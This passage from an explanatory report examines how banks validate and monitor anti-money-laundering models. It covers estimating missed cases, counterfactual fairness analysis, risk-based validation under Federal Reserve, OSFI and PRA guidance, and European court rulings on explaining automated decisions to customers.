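At half an hour each, 50,000 reviews would take 25,000 hours, which no bank is likely to spend on one test. For triage, 1,000 reviews give a usable answer because true cases are more common among closed alerts than among customers at large, and because the bank has far fewer closed alerts than customers to generalise to. A bank that closes alerts automatically can therefore reasonably be expected to know roughly how many true cases it closes.

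For models that raise their own alerts, the Dutch Banking Association considers simple random sampling often impractical and suggests concentrating on customers just below the threshold. Suppose 40,000 customers fall in that band and a sample of 1,000 contains 10 true cases. That implies about 400 missed cases in the band and a recall of at most about 67%, with an interval from 52% to 81%. Recall could be lower because the other 950,000 customers may include more missed cases. The bank can extrapolate from the band to lower scores, but the association acknowledges that this introduces statistical assumptions and that the method needs refining. The main assumption is that true cases become steadily rarer as the score falls. A form of laundering that is new to the model could have very low scores, and extrapolation would miss it. A sensible bank would use most of its reviews on the band and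 reserve some for customers chosen at random from everyone else.

Poor reviews can distort the result as much as a small sample. Sampled cases often get a shortened review. If analysts identify only half of the true cases this way, the estimate of 990 missed cases should be 1,980, and recall falls from 45% to 29%. The bank can check for this by mixing known cases into the sample without telling the analysts which they are.

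The sampled cases are harder to use for training than for measurement. Under the weighting method described earlier, the one suspicious customer in the random sample would represent 990 others. She would outweigh all 800 true alerts combined, and the next model would mostly learn to find customers like her. It is safer to keep a small random sample for testing and add its cases to the training data, with a capped weight, once several years of sampling have produced more of them.

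### Separating direct from indirect effects

The calculation that split the gap between groups A and B works for two groups and a single habit. In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, Lea Multerer and colleagues from the Swiss research institute IDSIA and the bank UBS extended it to full-scale detection models. They asked how much a model's alerts depend on the sending account's country, and whether that dependence arises through the account's behaviour.

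Their causal graph contains the country, the account's activity, the payment's other features and the model's decision. In it, the country affects the decision both directly and through activity. The other features also affect activity and the decision, and the graph allows for confounding between these features and the country through unobserved common causes. The researchers treat the path through activity as legitimate and the direct path as unfair.

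They define three effects of changing the country from a reference a′ to another country a. Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the payment and 0 if not, E is the average over payments, and M(a) is the activity the account would have if its country were a:

total effect = E[Ŷ(a, M(a))] − E[Ŷ(a′, M(a′))]

direct effect = E[Ŷ(a, M(a′))] − E[Ŷ(a′, M(a′))]

indirect effect = E[Ŷ(a, M(a))] − E[Ŷ(a, M(a′))]

The direct effect measures the result of changing the country while keeping activity as it would be in the reference country. The indirect effect measures the result of changing only the activity, and the two add up to the total effect. With group A as the reference and group B as the alternative, these formulas give the 0.28 and 1.92 percentage points in the earlier example.

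The synthetic data contained 5,078,345 payments over 18 days between 515,088 accounts at 30,470 banks. Of these payments, 5,177 (about 0.1%) were labelled as suspicious. The data did not include countries, so the researchers inferred each account's country from the name of its bank or, failing that, from the currency in which the bank paid most often. They measured an account's activity by adding the logarithm of its number of payments to the logarithm of their total value.

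They then trained three models with and without the new features. XGBoost combines many decision trees and resembles what a single bank might build from its own records. GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA are neural networks that also use the pattern of payments between accounts. The flip rate is the share of payments whose prediction changes when the sender's country is changed to the United States, the reference country. The last three columns give the median effect across 21 other countries, relative to the model's flagging rate for the reference country.

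| Model | F1 score without new features | F1 score with them | Flip rate | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15% | +49% | −1% | +51% |
| GNN-GIN | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.21% | −22% | −14% | −14% |
| GNN-PNA | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.14% | −6% | +9% | −15% |

XGBoost flagged payments from a typical country about 50% more often than American ones, almost entirely because of differences in activity. GNN-GIN improved most with the new features and was also most affected by the country itself, with direct effects ranging from −79% to +590%. For accounts labelled as French, a direct effect of +171% and an indirect effect of −141% largely offset each other, leaving a total of +29%. A bank that compared only alert rates would have seen a modest gap and missed the large direct effect. Both the payments and the assignment of countries were artificial,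 so the country names have no real-world meaning.

Multerer and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and fairness in these results, although the evidence for one is thin. GNN-GIN fits the description, but GNN-PNA was by far the most accurate model and depended on the country much less. With three models, the results are just as compatible with a weaker network relying on country because it needs to and a better one not needing to. Few banks could make use of this, because both networks learned from payments at thousands of banks.

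For payments from the reference country, GNN-PNA has a flagging rate of 0.035, while GNN-GIN's is 0.093 and XGBoost's is 0.248. The paper gives no unit, but the figures only make sense as percentages. If XGBoost flagged 24.8% of payments when 0.1% are suspicious, its precision could not exceed 0.4%, but its measured precision was 14%. A flip rate of 0.14% is therefore four times GNN-PNA's flagging rate of 0.035%. For both networks, changing the sender's country altered more predictions than the number of payments they would flag at the reference country. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the total effect, which may explain why GNN-PNA has many flips but small effects.

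### How far the results carry over to a bank

Using the United States as the reference group made the indirect effects look more general than they are. American accounts had an average activity score of 13.7, while the average in most other countries was close to 10. For XGBoost, Germany and Belgium had total effects of +47% and +50% relative to the United States, but their flagging rates differ from each other by only about 2%. A bank that tests its own model should try several reference groups.

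The graph is an assumption, as the researchers acknowledge, and one part of it is doubtful. It has no arrow from country to the payment's currency, although the researchers used currencies to assign some of the countries. When they changed a Swiss sender to an American one, the payment stayed in francs. A model could therefore have inferred the country from the currency, and the direct effect would not have shown it. This makes XGBoost's median direct effect of almost zero weaker evidence of fairness. With an arrow from country to currency, the researchers would have had to decide whether country may legitimately affect the model's output through currency, and a bank would have to decide this too.

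Changing a country inside a network also required a simplification, so the researchers changed it for every payment from that country at once and left the pattern of payments as it was. Their results therefore describe what would happen if all German accounts were American, but a customer who complains wants to know what would have happened if only her account had been. Some predictions for American senders also changed, although their country had not, because the software rescaled all the data after each change. The counterfactual activity came from another model, which explained 80% of the variation in activity. The activity measure also seems to cover all 18 days, including those reserved for testing, so leakage may explain part of the gain in accuracy.

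A bank could avoid the invented features by using its own customer records. All three effects depend only on the model's predictions, so the bank can calculate them without knowing who launders money and can include every customer, even the many whom nobody has investigated. But the calculation does not check whether the model's reaction to behaviour is justified. If the model scores foreign transfers highly because analysts used to investigate the people who made them, the resulting gap will appear as an indirect effect, on the path that the researchers call legitimate. To find out whether the gap is legitimate, the bank needs labels for customers it chose at random.

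## Validating a model in proportion to its risk

Thorough checks for bias and confounding take too much work for a bank to carry out all of them on every model it runs. Banks therefore rank their models by risk and reserve the fullest model validation for the riskiest. In model validation, people who did not build the model check that it is sound and fit for its purpose.

### How banks rank models

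A model's risk rank combines how likely the model is to be wrong with how much harm an error would do. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's non-binding guidance on model risk, calls the first part inherent risk. It grows with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the weakness of its data. The second part, materiality, combines the model's purpose with its exposure, or how much of the business relies on it. In Canada, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) adds the model's autonomy and its effect on customers. In the United Kingdom, under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, exposure can include the number of customers a model covers, and a model is also considered riskier if its training data do not represent those customers.

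Suppose a bank with 1,000,000 customers runs four systems.

| System | Purpose and autonomy | Exposure | Complexity | Effect on customers | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage model | Closes alerts that nobody then reads | 7,790 of 10,000 alerts a year | Moderate | Little direct effect, but missed laundering harms others | High |
| Alert-generating model | Raises alerts in place of the old rules; analysts decide | All customers | High, with hundreds of features | Questions, delayed payments, sometimes a closed account | High |
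| Customer risk score | Sets how heavily the bank checks each customer | All customers | Low, with 12 variables | Heavier or lighter checks | Medium |
| Language model that drafts SARs | Writes text that an analyst corrects and files | A few hundred reports a year | Very high | A false statement about a named person could reach the police | Medium |

The triage model ranks above the language model because nobody sees the triage model's mistakes, whereas an analyst reads every SAR the language model drafts. The language model would rank first if complexity were the only criterion. If it filed SARs by itself, it would belong in the top rank too. An American bank would have to rank the language model under the bank's own policy, since SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

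The other ranks also depend on how the bank uses each model. The alert-generating model could drop to medium if the old rules kept running alongside it, because they would catch some of what it missed. The customer risk score should move up if the bank uses it to refuse customers or feeds it into the alert-generating model.

Banks have argued for ranking financial crime models lower. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, published by the Wolfsberg Group in August 2025, holds that these models should not share a tier with models of financial risk, because errors in them do not threaten the bank in the same way. It suggests that banks consider how well the model detects crime, how risky the products are, what share of transactions it covers, how large the business is and whether any other control covers the same risk. The last criterion explains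 why the alert-generating model's rank depends on the old rules.

However, the list leaves out the effect on customers. The argument for lower ranks also conflicts with SR 26-2, which treats models that serve regulatory requirements as riskier than most. The Wolfsberg Group relied on a 2021 statement by the American agencies, which the agencies have since withdrawn.

The group's better argument is that an imperfect model may be worth running if it finds crime the bank would otherwise miss. This holds for an alert-generating model added to a bank's existing controls, but not for a triage model, which can only remove alerts. A triage model saves analysts time, and the bank has to show that they use that time to find more crime than the removed alerts would have revealed.

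### What a higher rank changes

Under E-23, the rank determines how deeply and how often the bank reviews a model, how much it documents and who may approve it. Neither OSFI nor the PRA sets fixed review intervals, and the OCC has told small American banks that they don't have to validate models every year. A large bank might choose the following.

| Rank | Depth | Independence | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
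| High | Validators rebuild key features, rerun the tests and train a rival model | Separate team that can stop the launch; a senior committee approves | Monthly monitoring, full validation every year |
| Medium | Validators check all the developers' tests and repeat the most important | Separate team; the head of the business unit approves | Quarterly monitoring, full validation every two years |
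| Low | Short checklist and a sample of outputs | A colleague who did not build the model | Yearly check, full validation only after a major change |

The PRA expects banks with approved capital models to give validators and developers separate reporting lines for all their models, so these banks can vary the depth and frequency of validation but not its independence. The Federal Reserve puts more weight on the rigour of the review than on reporting lines. It looks for "effective challenge" from people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to do so honestly and enough standing to get it changed.

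The Wolfsberg Group complains that validators, compliance staff and internal auditors often examine the same model from similar angles and make contradictory recommendations, so a new model takes months to launch instead of weeks. It proposes that validators test the method and data, compliance staff check the model against the bank's policies, and auditors assess the governance. Dividing the work this way seems sensible, since laundering methods change while a model waits for approval.

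### From purpose to overall performance

Validators start by comparing the triage model's purpose with how the bank uses it. The purpose might be to close cash and foreign-transfer alerts that are very unlikely to lead to a SAR. If developers built the model to sort the analysts' queue and the bank later began closing alerts with it, the model needs a new validation even if its code hasn't changed.

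A model's design should be no more complicated than its purpose requires. The Dutch Banking Association recommends removing features that contribute nothing. The bank then processes less personal data, and the model has fewer chances to learn coincidental patterns.

Validators next check the data and labels. They recalculate a sample of features from the original payments, because the developers' database and the live system may define "cash deposit" differently. They also establish what the label records. The Wolfsberg Group suggests that banks rate the quality of their past SARs and use the ratings in training, so that the model does not learn from defensive reports. This could improve the labels, but the raters work for the bank. Validators should have two people rate the same SARs separately, and check whether the low ratings went mostly to reports about one kind of laundering.

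A common measure of overall performance, AUROC, is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Because launderers are so rare, a model can have an excellent AUROC even if only 7% of its alerts are true. The Dutch Banking Association prefers AUPR, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC however rare launderers are, but only about 0.001 on AUPR if one customer in a thousand launders money. Validators still need to measure precision and recall at the threshold the bank will use, on data that wasn't used to build the model.

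### Performance for each laundering risk

A good overall result can hide a gap. Suppose the triage model keeps 270 of 300 true alerts, spread over three risks as follows.

| Laundering risk | True alerts | Kept by the model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring of cash | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Transfers to high-risk countries | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| VAT carousel fraud | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 300 | 270 | 90% |

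The model closes most of the true alerts on VAT fraud. There are only twenty such cases, but the 95% confidence interval for recall on them is about 8% to 42%, so chance can't explain the difference. Validators can build such a table only if someone has recorded which risk each case involved. Analysts have to record this by hand for the missed cases.

Many banks lack these records, especially for an alert-generating model that covers a new risk. The Dutch Banking Association describes an estimate based on feature attributions. The bank first assigns every feature to a laundering risk. It then adds up the attributions of each risk's features over all alerts, and divides the sum by the threshold:

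alerts for risk r ≈ (sum over all alerts of φᵢ for every feature i assigned to r) ÷ ε

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i and ε is the threshold. Suppose a model raises 1,000 alerts at a threshold of 0.80. Their average score is 0.90 and the baseline is 0.02, so the attributions add up to 1,000 × 0.88 = 880.

| Laundering risk | Sum of attributions | Divided by the threshold | Scaled to 1,000 alerts |
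|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring of cash | 440 | 550 | 500 |
| Transfers to high-risk countries | 264 | 330 | 300 |
| VAT carousel fraud | 132 | 165 | 150 |
| Money mules | 44 | 55 | 50 |
| All | 880 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

Dividing by the threshold gives 1,100 alerts when there were only 1,000, because most alerts score well above the threshold. Scaling the figures to the true total, as in the last column, avoids this overcount.

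The larger problem is the mapping of features to risks. Suppose one feature, payments to newly founded foreign companies, contributes 88 of the 264 for high-risk countries. Such payments are also typical of VAT carousel fraud. If the bank reassigns the feature to VAT fraud, the scaled estimate for high-risk countries falls from 300 alerts to 200, and the one for VAT fraud rises from 150 to 250, although the model and its alerts are the same. A bank could therefore make its coverage of VAT fraud look good by changing only the mapping.

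Validators should therefore ask investigators, rather than the developers, to review the mapping, and should recalculate the estimates after reassigning doubtful features. They can also test the mapping against a few hundred alerts for which an analyst has recorded the risk. A low estimate does not prove poor coverage, since the risk may be rare at this bank. In that case, the association suggests counting the features that address the risk and checking how strongly each is related to the score. If none is strongly related, the model is unlikely to detect the risk.

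The same sum over only the alerts that led to a SAR gives an estimate of how many SARs relate to each risk. Having investigators record the risk when they file is better, because it takes them seconds and doesn't depend on the mapping.

### From stability to approval

Validators test stability by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the results on many random samples of the test data. For the triage model, which keeps 2,210 alerts of which 270 are true, precision is 12.2% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The bank can use this to set a monitoring limit, for instance by investigating if precision falls below 10.8%, which is two standard deviations down. Validators should also retrain a high-ranked model a few times, because bootstrapping does not show how much another training run would change it. Splitting the test data by month shows whether performance was already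 declining.

Validators then check explanations, confounding and bias, repeating the developers' tests instead of relying on their report. They generate the explanation for the same alert twice to see whether the main reasons change, and check that the system stores a reason for every alert it closes. It makes sense to look for confounding before bias, because a feature that leaks the result of an investigation can distort the comparison between groups.

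The threshold is a business decision, but validators can show its consequences. For example, a stricter threshold might reduce the number of alerts from 2,210 to 1,500 and the true cases among them from 270 to 255. The 710 alerts removed would then contain 15 true cases, or one in 47. Management should say whether it is willing to pay for 47 investigations to find one more case, and the answer may differ between petty structuring and terrorist financing. The Dutch Banking Association mentions thresholds that adapt when the number of available analysts changes. If a model closes alerts, a bank would find such a threshold hard to defend as a risk-based approach, because the café owner's alert might get a review in March but none in August, when analysts are on holiday.

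The PRA says the documentation should let an outside expert understand the model and reproduce its results. OSFI also expects an inventory that lists each model's owner, version, data sources, approved uses, known limitations and next review date.

Under E-23, a bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other safeguards or can justify the use. For example, the triage model could go live for alerts on cash and high-risk countries while analysts continue to read every alert that might involve VAT fraud. The committee could also require a quarterly sample of closed alerts and let the approval lapse after a year unless someone renews it. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete, if the bank tells users about the limitations and restricts or closely monitors the use. Such early use is easier to justify for a model that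 raises extra alerts on a new kind of crime than for one that closes alerts.

### Replacing rules with a model

The Wolfsberg Group (2024) rejects the "no SAR left behind" standard, under which a model that replaces a bank's alert-generating rules must find every case that the rules found. Suppose that over a year the rules raised 10,000 alerts, which led to 300 SARs. On the same data, the model raises 4,000 alerts. The rules had also raised 2,500 of these, which led to 240 of the 300 SARs. Analysts investigate the other 1,500 and find 160 new cases.

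The model finds 400 cases from 4,000 alerts, while the rules found 300 from 10,000. It still fails the test because it misses 60 of the 300 that the rules found. To catch those 60, the bank might have to lower the model's threshold so far that nearly all the old false alerts returned. Some of the 60 were probably defensive reports, and others may have looked suspicious only because the rules used less information about the customer. The Dutch Banking Association would instead require a net improvement, such as more SARs in total or fewer false alerts.

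A net improvement can still hide a serious loss. Suppose the rules had found 30 human trafficking cases, and 25 of them are among the 60 SARs the model missed. The bank would lose most of its ability to detect a grave crime in exchange for more reports on cash. Some of the 160 new cases may also be weaker than they appear, because the analysts who judged them had read the model's explanations, which can raise confidence without improving accuracy. A test based on the number of SARs also rewards a bank for reporting more, a habit the Wolfsberg Group wants to end.

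The two positions differ less than they appear to. The Wolfsberg Group accepts in its 2025 statement that the missed SARs are worth examining if the bank rates their quality or expects another control to catch them. The PRA expects banks that make a material change to a model to compare its output before and after the change with actual outcomes, and replacing rules altogether is at least as big a change. To test the new system fairly, the bank could mix the 60 missed cases with 60 of the new ones and have senior investigators rate them all without knowing which system found each one. It could accept the loss of weak cases, but should keep a rule running wherever strong missed cases cluster around a single crime. AMLA's June draft would in any case require a documented transition plan.

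Some banks also do a parallel run, in which both systems operate side by side for a few months. The Wolfsberg Group calls this a relic of less advanced testing, and the Dutch Banking Association says it is not a default requirement. In the example, analysts would read 2,875 alerts in a three-month run instead of 1,000. Testing on past data costs much less and covers a longer period.

A parallel run is worth its cost when past data aren't enough to validate the model, either because old systems overwrote the information it needs or because the live data feed is new. It is also worth its cost if the bank could not easily switch the rules back on. When only the data feed is in doubt, the model can score live customers without anyone investigating the results, which costs very little.

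The case for a parallel run is much stronger for a triage model. Analysts already read all of the rules' alerts, so the bank can record which ones the model would have closed and wait for the analysts' verdicts. The bank does no extra investigations and only postpones the savings. It also gets outcomes for the low-scoring alerts, which it will stop getting once the model starts closing those alerts. Analysts should not see the scores during the run, because the scores could influence their verdicts.

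### Models whose workings the vendor withholds

Many banks buy their monitoring models from vendors. The PRA expects a bank to satisfy itself that the vendor has validated the model to the bank's own standards, and to check that the vendor's data and assumptions suit the bank's customers. These expectations, and similar American ones, are hard to meet when the vendor discloses little about the model.

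A bank can still learn a good deal about a product without seeing inside it. It can compare alert rates between groups, and it can run past alerts with known outcomes through the product to measure recall for each laundering risk. It can also vary one input at a time, such as the destination of a transfer, and record how the score changes. But to check for confounding, it needs a description of the training data, or a report from an independent expert who has inspected the model under a confidentiality agreement.

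A vendor may also retrain the product without the bank noticing. To detect this, the bank can keep a fixed set of 500 test customers and score them every week. If their scores change but their data have not, the model has changed. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of such changes and let the bank stay on the old version while it tests the new one. If the vendor refuses all of this, the bank can let the product raise alerts for analysts to read but not close any.

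International banks face a similar problem with models from their own head office. The Wolfsberg Group proposes validating the core model once and then testing only what differs in each country, such as the data feeds. The PRA allows a subsidiary to rely on its parent's validation if the standards match and the data and assumptions suit the subsidiary. This avoids repeated work, but customer behaviour also differs between countries. A model from a country where people rarely use cash could wrongly flag many cafés in a country where cash is common, so each country needs its own test of performance and bias.

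### Drift, retraining and revalidation

Validation tests a model at one moment, and the model's inputs or performance can change afterwards. Data drift is a change in the inputs, for example when customers switch from cash to cards. Model drift is a decline in performance, which can happen even with stable data if launderers change their methods. A fall in precision is the easiest warning sign to monitor, but precision can stay high while launderers move to a method the model doesn't recognise. A bank therefore also needs to regularly sample cases that score below the alert threshold.

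The Dutch Banking Association distinguishes three ways to update a model: refreshing it on recent data on a schedule, retraining it after a warning sign, and redeveloping it when retraining no longer helps. It considers full automation rarely practical because labels arrive late and a retrained model may no longer cover a particular risk. OSFI lists events that should prompt a review, including changes to the model or its data and breaches of performance limits.

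| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh, same features, results within limits | Short standard test, with coverage of each risk |
| New data source or changed definition | Review of the data and of every feature that uses them |
| Performance outside its limits | Search for the cause, with restrictions on use in the meantime |
| Changed threshold | New estimate of missed cases and of gaps between groups |
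| New use, such as closing alerts instead of sorting them | New rank and full validation |
| New law or a new kind of laundering | Check of purpose and coverage, possibly redevelopment |

Small changes to a model can add up to a large one. Suppose a bank retrains every month and requires a review if recall on VAT fraud falls by more than three percentage points from the previous version. A model that loses one point a month would lose 12 points in a year without triggering a review. Comparing each new version with the last one that validators approved would catch this decline. The PRA expects banks to test for material changes that build up over time in models that adjust themselves.

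### When accuracy, explanation and fairness pull apart

Validators sometimes find that the most accurate model is harder to explain or treats groups less equally than another. Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2025), in *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem*, propose a method in five stages for choosing a model that a bank can justify legally:

1. Lawyers identify the legal duties and commit to an interpretation of each.
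2. Lawyers and data scientists translate each duty into one or more technical measures, and choose a way to assess the result.
3. Data scientists combine the measures into sets and train a model on each set.
4. The team compares the models on every duty and on performance.
5. The team picks one and writes down the legal justification.

The reason to train several models is that nobody can predict how a measure taken to meet one duty will affect the others. A step that protects privacy, for example, may reduce recall or widen a gap between groups.

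Hanson and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented bank that classifies transactions as laundering or not. Its lawyers identify five duties: to avoid sex discrimination, to use no more personal data than necessary, to prevent the model from revealing personal data, to be able to explain the model, and to cover the risk of laundering. To cover the laundering risk, every model gives extra weight to laundering cases in training. The team addresses the other four duties through three choices, which give eight possible combinations. It can use logistic regression or a random forest. It can leave the data unchanged or make it k-anonymous, blurring personal details until each person shares them with at least six others, which helps with both duties on personal data. And it can either just remove gender from the training data or also adjust borderline decisions to bring results for men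 and women closer together.

Four of the eight sets show the trade-offs. The disparity figure measures how much outcomes differ by gender among customers with similar wealth from similar sources, so lower is better.

| Set | Model | K-anonymous | Borderline decisions adjusted | Recall | Precision | Gender disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistic regression | No | No | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
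| 3 | Logistic regression | Yes | No | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 7 | Logistic regression | Yes | Yes | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 8 | Random forest | Yes | Yes | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.07 |

The team chooses Set 3, giving up one point of recall compared with Set 1 for better data protection. The team accepts the gender disparity, reasoning that some disparity is normal and that unmeasured circumstances probably explain part of it, and recommends close monitoring.

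Hanson and colleagues call the case a toy example, and they derived these figures from earlier research as plausible values rather than measuring them. The accuracy, precision and recall they give together imply that about half of all transactions are laundering, so a real bank should expect far lower precision. The written justification describes Set 3 as a random forest, although the set's definition specifies a logistic regression. In a real validation file, that error would mean the bank had justified a different model from the one it deployed.

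The method is still useful because it requires a bank to compare alternatives and record its reasons. The choice of Set 3 over Set 7 is less convincing. With 300 known laundering cases, the two models would find about 279 and 267, a difference that could be due to chance. The disparity is almost four times as large in Set 3 as in Set 7, and the team should have tested its claim of confounding by "unmeasured circumstances". But Set 7 also has a legal problem, because adjusting borderline decisions means using customers' gender to score them.

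A validator facing this choice should first discard any model that misses a minimum the bank set before seeing the results, such as 85% recall for every major laundering risk. The validator should not choose among the rest based on differences within the margin of error. If neither remaining model is acceptable, as is arguably true of Sets 3 and 7, the validator should ask the developers to look for a third, perhaps by correcting the features that cause the disparity. The approving committee, with legal advice, should then decide how much recall to give up for fairness, because that is a judgement about the bank's duties rather than a technical finding.

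When a model is hard to explain, the bank can often compromise by changing how it uses the model, an option it doesn't have when a model is unfair. Suppose a neural network finds 5% more laundering than a readable model, but nobody can give a reliable reason for its low scores. The bank could use the network to raise alerts, which analysts investigate themselves, and use only the readable model to close alerts.

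## Human review and explanations for customers

Validation shows how often a model is wrong but not which customers it is wrong about, though a customer can often tell when it is wrong about them. If the bank closes the café owner's account over unexplained cash, she may be able to explain the cash with till receipts, provided she knows that cash was the problem. The bank has reason not to tell her, because it must not reveal that it has filed a SAR and does not want to teach launderers which behaviour raises an alert.

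### What a bank must hide and what it may hide

The ban on revealing SARs, known as the ban on tipping off, exists because a customer who learns of a report can move the money or destroy evidence. Kifid (2025), the Dutch complaints institute for financial services, reproduces the current Dutch version in a ruling on a closed account. Under this version, a bank must keep secret the report, any further information it gives the financial intelligence unit, any laundering investigation that follows, and discussions about whether to report.

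From July 2027, Article 73 of the AMLR replaces this list with broader wording. It also forbids banks to disclose that they are assessing, or have assessed, a customer's transactions for a possible report. Banks can still ask where money came from, because that is ordinary due diligence. But Dutch banks now tell customers "our system flagged your payment and we looked into it", which comes close to what Article 73 will forbid.

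No comparable ban stops a bank from disclosing its detection method. The bank *may* refuse to reveal its features and thresholds under exceptions to the GDPR's right of access, though in the Netherlands only as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Banks sometimes treat mandatory and optional secrecy as one general duty of silence, and at least one bank has lost a case because of this.

### When a score is itself a decision

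The GDPR's right to an explanation of a decision applies mainly where software alone makes the decision and the effects are serious. Banks usually reply that a person makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

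The judges held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, lenders refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. Any other reading would have left a gap, since the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could say it did not know how the score arose. Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this woman's case.

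Whether a bank's decisions draw strongly on a laundering model depends partly on the model's precision. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, only 7.4% of alerts were true. Analysts who dismiss the other 93% are unlikely to be drawing strongly on the model when they close an account. At OCBC, analysts confirmed 89% of the new model's alerts, which looks much more like the way lenders used SCHUFA's scores. A better model therefore brings a bank closer to automated decision-making, even if its staff work as before. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to answer the question, because an accurate model with careful analysts can produce the same rate as a poor model with careless ones.

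SCHUFA also involved two organisations, whereas a bank that builds its own model both produces the score and makes the decision. If its analysts approve whatever the model proposes, the bank has made an automated decision, even without the SCHUFA reasoning. It therefore seems too narrow for the bank to argue that the ruling does not apply because there is no gap in legal protection to close.

The ruling also matters for bias and confounding because, according to the CJEU, a national law that authorises automated decisions must make recital 71 of the GDPR, on sound statistics, errors and discrimination, binding. The recital therefore matters more where a bank relies on such a law to let software decide alone.

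### What an explanation must contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of a credit agency's automated assessment. The agency later gave her a score that showed very good credit and said it had weighted certain data about her equally, which could hardly explain the refusal. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and a year of other people's scores so that she could check the result.

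The judges required a fuller explanation than the agency had given, but a less detailed one than the expert had wanted. The customer is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, and an organisation is not excused from the duty because its system is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

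A counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed a decision, is useful to a loan applicant but dangerous in anti-money laundering, because it can show a launderer how to avoid detection. For example, a customer who is told "You would not have raised an alert if you had paid in less than €9,000 a month" could structure deposits to stay below that amount. A bank that explains an automated decision therefore needs another form of explanation, such as naming the behaviour without the amount at which it becomes suspicious.

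The ruling also requires an organisation that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data to give them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this because a country can't decide the outcome in advance. It did not say whether a bank that withholds information to prevent crime must follow the same procedure. The procedure would suit such a bank well, since a judge can examine a threshold without publishing it.

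Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, welcomes the judges' clarification that the GDPR right to an explanation covers the individual result. Some scholars had argued that it covers only a general description of the system. But he worries that the right now has little force in practice. Technical details that mean nothing to a customer could help a computer scientist acting for her, but under the ruling she cannot obtain them. He also doubts that overburdened authorities and courts can weigh large numbers of requests, so an organisation could use the procedure to stall.

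Like Cynthia Rudin, Douglas (2025) argues in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act* for models that people can read directly, because explanations added afterwards are a weak basis for challenging a decision. He would allow fully automated decisions only with such models. That rule is sound for a model that blocks accounts by itself, but less compelling when an analyst closes the account after an investigation, because the customer then needs the analyst's reasons, which don't have to be reconstructed from the model.

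### The bunq customer who asked why

The most direct ruling on transaction monitoring came between these two judgments. In September 2024 the district court in The Hague decided a case that Brenno de Winter, a Dutch security expert and privacy activist, had brought against the online bank bunq. According to A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case*, the monitoring system flagged one of his payments, and bunq asked him to document his income. The bank blocked his account before the deadline for his reply, then unblocked it on the day he sent the documents. He asked for the reasons for the investigation and the logic behind it.

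He received his contact details, nationality, number of payments and risk score, as well as the documents he had supplied and the public sources bunq had consulted about him. The court refused the rest on two grounds.

The first was that bunq had made no automated decision. The algorithm produced the hit on its own, but a hit has no consequences until somebody acts on it, and bunq explained that employees had taken every later step. Those steps included the premature block, so human involvement defeated his request for the model's logic even though it had not protected him from the mistake.

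The second ground was crime prevention, for which Dutch law allows exceptions to the right of access. The court found that bunq's interest in keeping its system effective outweighed the customer's interest in knowing why the system had picked him. It added that he had some explanation, since he knew that a payment had prompted the check and could see all his payments, but this would be little help to a customer trying to identify one payment among several hundred.

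Computable reports that De Winter announced an appeal. He believes bunq uses algorithms to classify customers' risk as well as to flag payments, and cites an earlier dispute between bunq and the Dutch central bank. The court had accepted bunq's statement that people set the risk profile. It's hard to see how a customer could disprove such a statement without the information he is asking for.

The finding on automated decisions will matter less from July 2027, because Article 76 of the AMLR also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI, but the crime-prevention ground will remain important. The Dutch Banking Association cites the case as confirming that anti-laundering duties can outweigh a request for a detailed explanation, and reads Article 76 as limiting openness towards individuals. The association overstates this limit, because the article grants customers an explanation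 and makes an exception only for SARs.

A&O Shearman suggests that a bank could also withhold its model's logic under the GDPR's general protection for the rights of others, including trade secrets. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a bank that does so must show the information to an authority or court. Trade secrecy also has a poor record in Dutch courts. Metikoš notes that Twitter, Uber and Ola all invoked such interests without success. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Kathmann and Dassen, 2026) refers to an Amsterdam appeal ruling of April 2026 that obliged X, formerly Twitter, to give a user full access to his data. Banks have more success because they can cite a public interest as well as their own.

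### An account closed after an alert

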